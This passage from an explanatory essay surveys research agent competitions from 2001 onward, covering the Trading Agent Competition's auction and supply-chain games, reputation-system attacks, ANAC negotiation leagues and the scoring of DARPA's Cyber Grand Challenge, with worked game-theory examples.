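For 2001 the organisers shortened the game to twelve minutes and closed one randomly chosen hotel auction each minute from the fourth to the eleventh. An agent that waited could now miss the room it needed. The organisers also made flight prices tend to rise, at rates that varied by flight and that agents could not see in advance. Agents therefore had to weigh the likely rise in flight prices if they waited against the risk of buying flights for a trip they could not complete.

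Stone writes that in 2000, good and bad agents differed most in how well they divided their purchases among their clients, a puzzle specific to this game. In 2001, many entrants solved that puzzle perfectly by building on methods published after the first year, so the important differences were in strategy. Agents could still rely on other bidders under the new rules. One of the top two agents in 2001, livingagents, let others find stable prices and took advantage of them, which *Decision-Theoretic Bidding* compares to KAPLAN's method.

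Late bidding also occurs outside tournaments. Stone and Greenwald cite research by Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels on eBay, where auctions closed at a fixed time and bidding at the last moment could be an equilibrium strategy. Amazon's auctions at the time stayed open for another ten minutes after each new winning bid, which removed the reason to wait. The TAC result therefore applies to real auctions with the same closing rule, and the comparison with Amazon suggests that the rule causes late bidding.

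### The rush for parts in 2003

TAC added a supply chain game in 2003, and a negotiation league later returned to the subject. Six agents each ran a company that assembled personal computers for 220 simulated days. Each day, an agent had 15 seconds to order parts from eight suppliers, schedule its factory and make offers to customers. The agent with the highest total profit won, and parts or computers left over at the end had no value.

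The trouble came from the suppliers' pricing formula. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, explain that a supplier based its price on how much of its capacity was still free between the current day and the delivery date. If $b$ is a part's base price, the formula amounts to

$$\text{price} = b\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{free capacity}}{\text{total capacity}}\right).$$

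A supplier with no free capacity charged the full base price, and one with half its capacity free charged 75% of it. At the start of the game, called day 0, suppliers had no commitments, so they charged 50% of the base price for every part, whatever the delivery date. Prices could never be lower afterwards. Customers were willing to pay between 75% and 125% of the combined base price of a computer's parts, so an agent that stocked up on day 0 could expect a good profit on almost every sale.

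TacTex, from the University of Texas, was the first agent to order aggressively. In its first qualifying game it asked every supplier for 8,000 of each part, and it won the round by a wide margin. Other successful agents began ordering more and more on day 0 and very little later. Estelle and colleagues noticed that nobody discussed this strategy on the competition's message boards, possibly because entrants realised how valuable it was. By the second seeding round, every agent that finished above Estelle and colleagues' entry was using it.

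Each agent had a good reason to buy its parts on day 0, but together they made the game worse for everyone. The average number of customer requests per day could start anywhere from 80 to 320 and then drift, so agents that bought a year's parts on day 0 did so before they knew how many computers customers would want. If demand turned out to be low, these agents would sell computers at almost any price because they had already paid for the parts. Early orders also used up the suppliers' capacity, which made later parts more expensive and gave the remaining agents even more reason to order early.

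The University of Michigan's agent, Deep Maize, suffered more than most because its strength was forecasting demand and adjusting to it during the game. In the early rounds, its designers had avoided large day-0 orders to avoid encouraging other teams to place them. After the first semifinal, they switched to blocking other agents' day-0 orders.

Deep Maize now asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each part by day 30. A supplier could make only 500 a day, so this was 170 days' production. Under the rules, a supplier that couldn't meet a deadline had to make two offers, one for whatever it could deliver on time and one for the full quantity at a later date. It had to reserve capacity for both until it received an answer, so for the rest of day 0 it couldn't offer other agents any delivery before about day 172. Deep Maize then accepted the smaller offer, for at most 14,000 units, and rejected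 the larger one, which released the capacity. By then the other agents had missed day 0, when parts were cheapest.

The blocking sometimes failed. Suppliers handled requests in random order, so other agents' orders sometimes came first, and a supplier that had already committed 50 days' capacity could not offer the full 85,000 units before the game ended. The game's designers had also foreseen this kind of request, and an agent that refused offers lost priority with suppliers on later days. The Michigan team judged that this mattered little when its rivals did most of their buying on day 0.

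During the next semifinal, an entrant asked in the chatroom why its agent couldn't get hard disks. Deep Maize came second in its group of six, and the results of the two groups suggest that blocking day-0 orders helped the other agents too. Agents in Deep Maize's group earned an average of about $7 million per game, excluding one game in which the agent HarTAC disconnected and lost $364 million. Agents in the other group, where nobody blocked day-0 orders, lost an average of about $17.5 million per game.

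That comparison is weak evidence because the groups contained different agents. A better one comes from three agents that played in the other group and then met Deep Maize in the final:

| Agent | Average profit without Deep Maize, semifinal ($ million) | Average profit with Deep Maize, final ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex | −15.54 | 5.02 |
| Botticelli | −4.83 | 3.33 |
| WhiteBear | −9.58 | −3.45 |

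All three did better when an opponent blocked their early orders, although their other opponents and the level of demand had also changed. RedAgent, from McGill University, won the final with an average of $11.61 million, ahead of Deep Maize with $9.47 million. RedAgent had also placed large day-0 orders in the seeding rounds, but blocking harmed it less because it could keep buying parts during the game. The final thus rewarded adapting to changing conditions, which the game was supposed to test.

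### Working out which strategies are stable

Estelle and colleagues wanted firmer evidence than a few tournament games could provide, so they used empirical game-theoretic analysis. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst first chooses a few strategies to study, here "aggressive" (order heavily on day 0) and "patient" (order as needed). With six agents, there are seven possible mixes, from no aggressive agents to six. The analyst runs each mix many times, since demand varies from game to game, and records the average profits.

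| Aggressive agents | Profit of each aggressive agent ($ million) | Profit of each patient agent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | −8 |
| 5 | −2 | −15 |
| 6 | −8 | – |

The analyst then checks each row to see whether any agent would gain by switching while the others stay as they are. When all six agents are patient, each earns 10, but one that turns aggressive earns 12, as the next row shows. In that row, a patient agent earns 7 and could earn 10 by switching. Patient agents gain by switching in every later row too, including the one with five aggressive agents, where the last patient agent can cut its loss from 15 to 8. Only the bottom row is stable, because an aggressive agent that became patient there would lose 15 instead of 8. All six agents therefore lose 8 when they could each have earned 10, so the game has the structure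 of a six-player prisoner's dilemma.

An agent that makes heavy day-0 orders impossible can help its rivals, because the other five have to be patient whatever they intended, and the result moves back towards the top of the table. Estelle and colleagues confirmed in their controlled experiments that blocking raised profits across the field, though they describe the results as narrow in scope.

The number of runs needed limits how many strategies an analyst can include. A supply chain game took 55 minutes, so 50 runs of each of the seven mixes would take one server about 13 days. Six agents choosing among ten strategies can form 5,005 mixes, and 50 runs of each would take about 26 years.

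The same method can help organisers choose rules. For example, it shows that a fee for ordering heavily on day 0 may be large enough to prevent a race but too small to end one. If all six agents in the example are patient, a fee of 4 keeps them patient, because the first to become aggressive would earn 8 instead of the 10 it earns by staying patient. If all six are already aggressive, each loses 12 with the same fee, but an agent that became patient would lose 15, so the race continues. The fee would have to exceed 7 to end it.

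*Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) uses as its example a procurement behaviour that the designers of a supply chain competition had tried to discourage. They had made several rule changes, but these were not enough. Vorobeychik and colleagues estimated how the outcome depended on one key parameter of the rules, and concluded that no reasonable setting was likely to have the desired effect. The organisers substantially revised the suppliers' pricing for 2004, since most people regarded it as a design flaw.

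The incentive to buy early thus persisted through rule changes more than the organisers had hoped. Such an extreme incentive is much less likely outside the tournament, since few real manufacturers would promise most of a year's output at half price to whoever asked first, or reserve it for a customer that meant to refuse it. The method has been applied more widely than the finding, and Wellman and colleagues cite later analyses of the removal of space debris and the adoption of real-time payments.

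### Markets that competed for traders

In TAC's 2007 market design game, entrants supplied the markets and the organisers supplied the traders, reversing the usual roles. The traders learned from experience where they made the most profit. Each entrant could decide which offers its market accepted, how it matched buyers with sellers and what fees it charged. A market's score gave equal weight to its share of all markets' profits, its share of the traders, and the proportion of its offers that led to a trade.

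The organisers of the 2007 TAC Market Design game did not reveal which days counted towards the score until those days had passed. Entrants still knew roughly how long a game would last, and most of their markets charged little at first, to attract traders, and much more near the end. *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us* (Niu, Cai and colleagues, 2009) reports that these higher late charges brought in large sums but few points, because the score depended on each market's share of the day's profits, not the amount.

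IAMwildCAT won the tournament. Nick Jennings, who led Southampton's prisoner's dilemma team, helped design the entry. The result rested on little evidence, since technical problems left time for only two games in three days, and not every market took part in both. Niu and colleagues later ran ten games with the eight entries they could get to work. IAMwildCAT again came first, averaging 240 points, and PSUCAT again came second, with 209. Two entries that had technical problems in the tournament moved up the ranking.

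When Niu and colleagues had the markets compete in pairs, the order was less clear. IAMwildCAT lost narrowly to PersianCat, which had finished sixth. Their average daily scores, including games against copies of themselves, make a real example of a game with two strategies:

| | against IAMwildCAT | against PersianCat |
|---|---|---|
| **IAMwildCAT's score** | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| **PersianCat's score** | 0.62 | 0.64 |

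PersianCat won their meetings by 0.62 to 0.61. But an entrant facing IAMwildCAT would do better to enter a copy of it, for 0.66, than to enter PersianCat. Likewise, the best reply to PersianCat is another PersianCat. Each is therefore stable once everybody uses it. If a fraction $p$ of opponents use IAMwildCAT and the rest use PersianCat, the two earn the same when

$$0.66p + 0.61(1-p) = 0.62p + 0.64(1-p),$$

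which gives $p = 3/7$. Above that share IAMwildCAT earns more and would spread, and below it PersianCat would.

Adding a third market upsets this balance. PSUCAT scored 0.74 against PersianCat, more than the 0.64 that PersianCat scored against itself, so a population of PersianCats is no longer stable once PSUCAT is available. When Niu and colleagues added either PSUCAT or a market called jackaroo, IAMwildCAT eventually took over from almost any starting mix of markets.

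The organisers' own market, MetroCat, outscored its opponent in every pairing. It was a standard double auction that accepted only offers likely to find a match, judging by past trades. It charged no registration fee, so unsuccessful traders had little reason to leave. They added to its share of traders, while its acceptance rule kept their hopeless offers from lowering its success rate. The software that entrants received before the tournament included MetroCat. Niu and colleagues compare it to the forgiving sample program that Axelrod sent to his entrants, which would have won if anyone had submitted it. MetroCat's result warrants some caution because the organisers had also written the game.

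A trading strategy's reputation can rest on a narrow set of tests. Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), a strategy for double auctions, seemed to outperform all the other trading algorithms that AI researchers had published, but it had been tested only against those algorithms and only in very simple markets. In more than 3.4 million simulated sessions under conditions closer to those of real financial markets, AA did not dominate.

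### The case for competitions and the use of old agents

Stone concluded in 2003 that the benefits of competitions outweighed the hazards, drawing on his experience in TAC and the robot football tournament RoboCup. One hazard is that people put winning ahead of the science, especially when prize money gives them a reason to keep successful techniques secret. TAC and RoboCup therefore offered no prize money and invited winners to publish their methods instead. Another hazard is that the first year's winner is likely to be whoever best handles the details of a particular simulator. Stone's remedy was to repeat the contest, as TAC did with the travel game, until many teams could handle those details and had to compete on more general skills.

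He also preferred a general clause against unsporting behaviour to detailed rules, because he thought detailed rules would have loopholes or rule out good ideas, even though a general clause could lead to heated arguments. TAC's organisers reserved the right to disqualify agents that violated "the spirit of fair play". Such a clause would be hard to apply in cases like Deep Maize's. Its designers ordered parts they did not intend to buy to keep them from others, which sounds unsporting, but they did so to counter a flaw in the rules, and most entrants benefited.

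One benefit Stone mentions is that a deadline forces researchers to build complete agents instead of perfecting one component and ignoring the rest. Competitions also make trading strategies public. Financial companies presumably had their own automated traders, but they rarely revealed how these worked or even that they used them.

The main argument of Ketter and Symeonidis (2012), in *Competitive Benchmarking*, is that TAC gave researchers a place to compare their methods, which they cannot do in real markets because those are private. They count more than 350 entries over about ten years and more than 30 research teams that took part regularly. TAC added a game about bidding for search engine advertisements in 2009 and Power TAC, a simulated electricity market in which agents act as brokers, in 2011. Ketter and Symeonidis admit that only teams with strong programming skills had been able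 to enter, which kept out economists among others.

Ketter chaired the association that ran TAC, and Symeonidis was general chair of the 2012 competition, so their account is partly an argument for their own project. They write that the procurement flaw in the supply chain game was eventually solved, but they don't explain how, and Vorobeychik and colleagues had found earlier attempts to fix it inadequate. They rate how easily findings from each game apply to real life, giving "basic" to the travel game, "partial" to the supply chain and market design games, and "full" to Power TAC. Power TAC had not yet officially launched, so its rating could only describe what they hoped it would achieve. They also say that real trading environments still made limited use of AI methods.

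Their strongest argument is for releasing agents after a tournament and experimenting with them. TAC followed a yearly cycle in which teams built agents, competed, released the agents, ran experiments with everyone's agents, published the results and started again with an updated simulation. Stone had recommended much the same. A researcher who wants to test a new technique usually has to write the opposing agents too, and may unintentionally write weak ones. Released agents give the researcher opponents that other people tried their best to make strong. They also let researchers replay a tournament often enough to separate skill from luck, as Niu and colleagues did with the market design game.

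However, collections of old agents are seldom complete. One of the 2007 finalists, PhantAgent, was never in TAC's repository. Niu and colleagues had to leave out another, Havana, because it depended on commercial software for which they had no licence. Most of the other teams had released only compiled programs, without the source code. Such programs can compete in new games but are much harder to study, repair or adapt to new rules.

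## Trust and negotiation contests, 2005 to 2025

In the TAC games, the simulator carried out every sale, so no agent could take a rival's money and deliver nothing. From 2005 onwards, researchers also built contests in which agents could lie to one another, break promises or hide their preferences.

### Buying opinions from rivals

In the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, agents competed as art appraisers. Clients paid $100 per appraisal, and more accurate agents received more clients in the next round. The paintings came from ten eras, and each agent knew some eras better than others. An agent could pay to form its own opinion, buy a rival's opinion for $10, or pay $1 for a reputation report, in which one rival rated another. Rivals could lie, or take the money and send nothing. The agent with the most money at the end won.

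The University of Southampton's agent, IAM, won the 2006 competition against 16 other entries. Two of its designers, Rajdeep Dash and Nick Jennings, had also worked on Southampton's colluding prisoner's dilemma team, but this time the agent gave honest answers to anyone who had not cheated it. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, explain how it decided what to buy. If an agent spends $C$ dollars on its own opinion, the typical error, as a fraction of the painting's value, is

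$$s + \frac{0.5}{C},$$

where $s$ depends on how well the agent knows the era and is lower for experts. With $s = 0.5$, spending $4 gives an error of 0.625, and spending $10 reduces it only to 0.55. But averaging the $4 opinion with an equally good one from a rival, for another $10, reduces the error to about 0.44, because independent errors partly cancel out. IAM therefore always spent $4 on its own opinion and bought more from rivals that had proved reliable. It gave each opinion a weight inversely proportional to the square of its expected error, so a rival with half the error counted four times as much.

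IAM detected lying rivals by comparing their past opinions with the paintings' true values. It ignored a rival's opinions if the errors were larger than even the least expert honest appraiser was likely to make. Once it put the probability that a rival was cheating above 95%, it stopped buying that rival's opinions and spent only a cent producing each opinion it sold to that rival.

Five agents played ten games in the final, and IAM's average profit of $131,583 was 28% higher than the runner-up Neil's. IAM bought most of its outside opinions from Sabatini, whose opinions had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 1.3 million for an agent called Joey.

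Reputation reports made almost no difference. IAM never bought one, and Neil, the only finalist that did, spent about 1% of its costs on them. Teacy and colleagues give two reasons. With only five agents in a game, each could quickly learn from experience which others to trust. The rules also defined a reputation report only as a number between 0 and 1, so a buyer couldn't know what the seller meant by 0.7. They conclude that reputation is most valuable when direct experience is hard to get and everyone agrees on what a rating means. The contest therefore revealed little about reputation, although it had been designed to compare ways of using it.

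Agents in the final also sent more opinions than they were paid for. If buyers had paid for all of them, IAM would still have won, but by only 4%, and Joey would have moved from last place to third. Teacy and colleagues do not claim these alternative scores are correct, because some of the opinions may have been unsolicited.

### Attacking reputation systems directly

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen (2009) tested whether a determined cheat could defeat the reputation systems that researchers had proposed for online markets. They decided against the ART testbed because its agents were both buyers and sellers, which made it hard to isolate the effect of a seller's strategy, and because its fixed prices ruled out some of the attacks they had in mind. Instead, they simulated a market with 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half the time,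 and 250 attackers. Buyers paid in advance and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them.

One of the systems they attacked, the Beta Reputation System, shows why such attacks are possible. It counts a seller's honest sales, $h$, and dishonest sales, $d$, and estimates the chance that the next sale will be honest as

$$\frac{h+1}{h+d+2}.$$

A seller that has cheated in all three of its sales has a rating of 1/5, but it can return to 1/2 by opening a new account. The formula also weights all sales equally, so a seller with nine honest sales at $5 and one fraud at $500 has a rating of 10/12, or 83%.

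Kerr and Cohen tested four attacks:

- **Re-entry:** the seller cheats every customer for a while, abandons the account and opens another.
- **Reputation lag:** the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 before the complaints catch up, and then changes accounts.
- **Value imbalance:** the seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones.
- **Proliferation:** the seller offers the same goods through many accounts. With nine accounts and one honest competitor, it gets 90% of the buyers who choose at random, even if it never cheats anyone.

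The table gives an attacker's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so any figure above 100 means the attack was more profitable than selling honestly.

| System | Random cheating | Re-entry | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Proliferation | All except proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 5,573 | 139 | 146 | 332 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 229 | 59 | 126 | 307 | 288 |
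| TRAVOS | 58 | 310 | 74 | 225 | 318 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 263 | 270 | 200 | 492 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 292 | 101 | 35 | 521 | 578 |

Researchers had usually tested their systems against random cheats, and four of the five systems made that kind of cheating unprofitable. All five failed against re-entry and proliferation. For the last column, attackers ran the other three attacks at once through separate accounts. They did not know which system the market used and did not need to, because accounts whose attack failed sold nothing.

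Four of IAM's designers had also created TRAVOS, which discounts each buyer's reports according to that buyer's past accuracy. Kerr and Cohen's buyers always told the truth, so the discounting only slowed the spread of accurate warnings. Once a TRAVOS buyer had enough experience of a seller, it also ignored other buyers' reports, so it had to discover for itself when that seller began to cheat. Kerr and Cohen also defeated their own system, Basic Trunits, which makes sellers stake units of trust on each sale but gives every new account some units to start with.

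Kerr and Cohen's method revealed more about security than the ART competition did. The ART entrants were trying to make money and could do so without reputation reports, so they had no reason to find out how to corrupt the reports. Kerr and Cohen set out to break the systems and designed a market in which an attack could work. The exact profits depend on that market, in which two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest and new accounts were free. But similar attacks worked against systems built on different principles, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one design.

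Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that an agent alternating between honesty and cheating can exploit four trust models indefinitely if it chooses the right cycle length. A fifth model, AER, resists any single fixed cycle. *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) shows that cheating before complaints arrive is an effective strategy for a trader about to leave the market.

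### When entrants revise their agents

Kerr and Cohen's attackers never changed their methods, but real traders learn from experience. Manisterski, Lin and Kraus (2008), in *Understanding How People Design Trading Agents over Time*, had 32 computer science graduate students write agents for a trading game. Two groups, of 15 and 17 students, each played four tournaments. After each of the first three, every student received complete logs of their agent's games and could submit a revised version.

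Two players each started with eight resources, worth 10 points apiece, and earned another 200 points for holding a particular set of three. In one group's game, one player already had its set and the other needed two of that player's resources. In the other group's game, one player needed two resources and the other needed one. The players had ten rounds to agree on exchanges, but agreements weren't binding and both players sent their resources at the same time, so either could promise a resource and send nothing.

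If both players complete their sets, they score 560 points between them. But in equilibrium neither sends anything, for the same reason that players defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. A player without its set then finishes with 80 points.

The agents did better than this equilibrium in every tournament, but their average score fell towards it. In the game where only one player needed resources, that player completed its set 55% of the time in the first tournament and 30% in the second. Completion rates also fell in the other game and kept falling through the fourth tournament.

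Manisterski and colleagues read the students' code to find out why. Most students had not made their agents drive harder bargains, and some had made them more generous. But the agents broke more of the agreements they made. Some did so regardless of how the other side behaved. Others stopped delivering once an opponent seemed unreliable, which protected them but prevented trades that would have helped both players.

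Grades depended on students' own points, not their rank, so a wish to beat classmates doesn't explain the decline. The rules probably contributed, because agents played anonymously and could not carry a good reputation from one game to the next. The study covers only two versions of one game, but it shows that agents can look more cooperative in a first tournament than they will be once their owners have read the logs.

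### How slow bargainers profit from fast ones

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010, any deal the agents reached was final, so broken promises were not a problem. Entrants had to work out how much to concede to an opponent whose preferences they didn't know.

Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, describe the rules of the 2011 competition, which attracted 18 teams. Two agents took turns making offers (the alternating-offers format). Each offer covered several issues at once, such as the brand, hard disk and monitor of a laptop. Each agent had a private utility function that gave every possible deal a value between 0 and 1. If the two agents had not agreed after three minutes, both got nothing. In some scenarios, a deal worth $U$ at the start fell in value to $U d^t$ at time $t$, where $t$ ran from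 0 to 1 and both agents knew the discount factor $d$. An agent's final score was its average utility over all its negotiations, excluding those against a copy of itself.

A simplified example shows which behaviour this scoring rule rewards. Two agents divide 100 points. A fast agent begins by demanding all 100 and lowers its demand steadily to 0 at the deadline. A slow agent lowers its demand only from 100 to 75. They reach a deal when their demands add up to 100:

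$$(100 - 100t) + (100 - 25t) = 100, \qquad t = 0.8.$$

The slow agent gets 80 points and the fast one 20. Two fast agents meet halfway and get 50 each, while two slow agents still want 75 each at the deadline and get nothing. In a round robin of eight agents, the averages are:

| Slow agents among the eight | Each slow agent's average | Each fast agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 45.7 |
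| 3 | 57.1 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 22.9 | 24.3 |

A slow agent wins as long as enough fast agents concede to it. With four slow agents, a fast agent can raise its average score from 32.9 to 34.3 by becoming slow. With five, no agent gains by switching, though each scores far less than the 50 points it would earn if all eight were fast.

In 2012 ANAC introduced reservation values, the utility each agent receives if the negotiation ends without a deal. An agent should refuse any offer worth less than that. If every agent in the example has a reservation value of 30, the fast agent stops conceding at 30. The slow agent still demands 75 at the deadline, so there is no deal and both get 30. A single slow agent among eight now averages 30 and comes last, while the fast agents average 47.1. A slow agent willing to lower its demand to 70 would still get 70 from each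 fast agent, but when reservation values are private it has to guess how far to concede.

The 2011 winner, HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology, behaved much like the slow agent. Baarslag and colleagues measured how much each finalist conceded on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (accepting the other side's favourite deal). Against an opponent that conceded steadily, HardHeaded conceded only 0.04, while IAMhaggler2011, from Southampton, conceded 0.42. Agents that conceded less to this opponent scored higher, and the relationship was strong ($R^2 = 0.86$). Against an opponent that never conceded, agents that conceded more scored slightly better, because stubborn agents got no deal, but the relationship was weak ($R^2 = 0.20$).

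When HardHeaded played IAMhaggler2011 in the tournament, HardHeaded scored 0.91 on average and IAMhaggler2011 scored 0.61. When two copies of HardHeaded played each other, they averaged only 0.58 each. In the largest scenario, a negotiation over electricity use with 390,625 possible deals, the two copies never reached an agreement and scored zero.

Another finalist, Nice Tit-for-Tat, matched its opponent's concessions and did not retaliate against tougher offers. It was in a statistical tie with three other agents for fourth to seventh place. Reciprocity was less useful than in Axelrod's tournaments, partly because agents could not remember earlier opponents. Each negotiation used a fresh copy of each agent, and the rules forbade storing data, so an agent could not treat a hard bargainer differently the next time they met.

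### Whether winners stayed ahead

Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University, won the 2011 qualifying round with an average score of 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708. It first tested whether an opponent adapted to it. It then held firm if the opponent did, and otherwise conceded to avoid ending without a deal. HardHeaded won the final with 0.749 to Gahboninho's 0.740. The ten weakest agents had been eliminated by then, including opponents that Gahboninho had exploited. But the scenarios had also changed, and the teams had spent two weeks improving their agents, so the two rounds alone can't show which change put HardHeaded ahead.

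Baarslag and colleagues therefore used empirical game-theoretic analysis to see what would happen in other fields of agents. Because every negotiation involved only two agents, they could calculate the result of all 6,435 possible mixes of the eight finalists' strategies from 64 pairwise scores. Starting from each mix, they repeatedly let one agent switch to whichever strategy would raise its score most. From 37% of the mixes, this led to a stable field of seven Gahboninho agents and one Nice Tit-for-Tat. From the other 63%, it led to a cycle of mixes in which the agents using HardHeaded always scored highest.

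The result also depended on the scenario. In the electricity negotiation, every starting mix led to seven Gahboninho agents and one HardHeaded, which won. In a grocery-shopping scenario, many possible deals were poor for both sides, so agents had to search for good ones. More than half the starting mixes there led to only IAMhaggler2011 agents, although IAMhaggler2011 had finished well behind in the tournament.

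HardHeaded's victory also depended on leaving out matches between copies of the same agent, which Axelrod had included in his tournaments. Adding the published scores for those matches puts Gahboninho first, by 0.736 to 0.727.

High-ranking agents did not keep their positions in later experiments and competitions. Agent K, which won in 2010, entered the 2011 competition unchanged and finished in the group tied for fourth to seventh. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that DoNA, the runner-up in 2014, lost to every other agent in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. The advice to concede little to an opponent that is already conceding therefore transfers to new settings better than any one agent's ranking.

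### Changing the scenarios

ANAC's organisers asked entrants to supply the negotiation scenarios, partly to avoid favouring any approach. Each team submitted a scenario with its agent, and the 2011 finalists provided new ones for the final so that agents would gain nothing from being tuned to the qualifying round. The rules also forbade agents from recognising a particular scenario and using their designers' knowledge of the other side's preferences.

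This method had its own bias towards agents that concede little, because most teams submitted small scenarios in which both sides could do well. Such scenarios were perhaps easier to design. They also had less influence on the ranking than their number suggests. In six of the eight final scenarios, the worst agent scored at least 80% of the best agent's score, so the two most competitive scenarios strongly influenced the result.

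Software can exchange tens of thousands of offers within the three-minute time limit, and in some negotiations the agents exchanged several million. Many agents could therefore search for acceptable deals at random instead of working out what the opponent wanted. Baarslag and colleagues suggest a minimum delay between offers, because network delays would limit how quickly real agents could exchange them.

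The organisers also changed the task every year. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) lists learning across several negotiations in 2013, very large negotiations in 2014 and negotiations between more than two parties in 2015. These changes made it harder to win with an old agent, but they also make it difficult to tell whether agents improved from one year to the next. The paper concludes that no strategy was best in every scenario and that overly nice agents were exploited.

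### A separate track for collusion

ANAC's organizers had learned from the prisoner's dilemma competitions of 2004 and 2005. In 2011, an institution could enter several agents, but different people had to develop them independently, and nobody could design an agent to help another agent.

The Supply Chain Management League, which joined ANAC in 2019, allowed some collusion rather than banning it outright. Each agent manages a factory that buys materials from other factories and sells them its products. Unlike the computer makers in TAC's supply chain game, these factories have no suppliers with fixed pricing formulas to exploit. According to ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026), there is no central market, and agents negotiate every purchase and sale privately in pairs. An agent may hold several negotiations at once, and what it should pay for materials in one depends on what it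 can sell in another.

According to SCML's documentation of the league, the standard track puts only one copy of each agent in a market, so that copies cannot collude. A separate collusion track placed several copies of an entrant's agent in the same market and let them work together. For example, factories under one owner could sell to one another cheaply and charge everyone else more. By 2020 the two tracks had separate rankings, and ANAC (2021) added a simpler game, OneShot, as a third track. *Agent Merchant*, an entrant's account of the 2020 league, reports that the organisers ranked agents by their median score across all simulations. With a median, a single disastrous game has little effect on the ranking.

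Separating the tracks improved on the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest because collusion could no longer decide who won the main competition. It is less clear what the collusion track taught about collusion. ANAC's *SCML 2022 Final Results* shows that some entrants submitted the same agent to both tracks, but there seems to be no published analysis of how the copies cooperated or how much they gained. The track also tested only the easiest kind of collusion, between agents that share an owner and, like Southampton's helpers, have no incentive to stop cooperating.

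### Deception as part of the score

ANAC now runs several leagues. In ANAC's *The Automated Negotiation League* (2025), agents had to negotiate a sequence of deals instead of a single one. The competition took place in Montreal alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

The theme for 2026 was deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* explains that an agent earns one reward for the deal it reaches and another for how well it deceives its opponent. The challenge builds on a weakness in methods earlier entrants used. HardHeaded, for example, estimated its opponent's preferences by counting how often each option appeared in the opponent's offers. An agent whose reward depends mostly on price could mislead it by repeatedly asking for an early delivery date, then concede the date for a better price.

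Hiding one's preferences had always been useful in ANAC, but only because it could lead to better deals. Rewarding deception directly should produce more deceptive agents to test defences against. But a high score is no longer enough to show that an agent negotiates well, because agents also earn points for misleading their opponents, even when this does not improve the deal.

The 2026 competition, held with IJCAI in Bremen, also included a league for agents that bargain with people. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) says these agents exchange text as well as formal offers, which brings the format closer to negotiation between language models. ANAC expects to run the same leagues in Kyoto in August 2027.

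## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014 to 2016: scoring attack and defence

Kerr and Cohen wrote the attacks in their experiment themselves, so their results covered only the attacks they had thought of. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016 and left finding attacks to the entrants. Each team built a system that had to find security flaws in unfamiliar software, prove that the flaws were real and repair them without human help. In the final, the systems also attacked one another.

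The flaws were mostly mistakes in handling memory. For example, a program might set aside space for a 20-character name but never check the length of the name it receives. A longer name then overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. DARPA declined to define a flaw in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). A system proved that a flaw existed by sending the program an input whose effect the organisers' instruments could detect, such as a certain kind of crash, so nobody had to judge whether a reported flaw was genuine.

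DARPA also made it hard to prepare for particular programs. All the scored programs were new, followed no known network protocol, and ran only on DECREE, a simple operating system DARPA built for the contest. More than a hundred teams took part in the online qualifier in 2015, where their systems had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs. Seven advanced to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, which offered prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

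### The scoring formula

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organisers couldn't score security alone. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, their own account of the scoring, explain that they multiplied three numbers so that nobody could win by excelling at only one of them:

$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

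Availability measured how well a repaired program still did its job, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was the worse of two scores, one for the share of functional tests the program passed and one for the extra memory, computing time and file space it used. In the qualifier, a program could use 10% more memory or time without penalty, but it scored zero if it used twice as much.

Security in the qualifier depended mainly on reference attacks, which the authors of the programs had to supply along with the flaws they planted. Let $R$ be the share of reference attacks that a repaired program stopped, and let $C$ be 1 if it also stopped every attack submitted by entrants and 0 otherwise. Then

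$$\text{security} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R = 0, \\ 1 + \dfrac{R + C}{2} & \text{if } R > 0. \end{cases}$$

Evaluation was 2 if the system submitted an attack that worked against the original program, and 1 if it didn't. Suppose a system submits such an attack, and its repaired program runs at full speed but stops only one of two reference attacks and fails to stop another entrant's attack. The system scores 1 × 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 out of a maximum of 4.

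### Sock puppets in the qualifier

Because the qualifier took place online, one team could have entered under many names, as Slany and Kienreich had done with their invented student. The rules forbade this, but the organisers assumed that somebody might try. They worked out how a cheat could profit, an exercise that DARPA calls threat modelling, and in May 2015 they published some of the results to explain why they had rejected more generous scoring rules:

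- If entrants could earn credit for several attacks on one program, a system could find a single flaw and submit thousands of slightly different attacks on it. The organisers therefore scored only one attack per program.
- If an attack earned more for each rival's patch that it defeated, sock puppets could plant secret flaws in their own patches and tell their owner how to trigger them. Evaluation therefore depended only on the original program.
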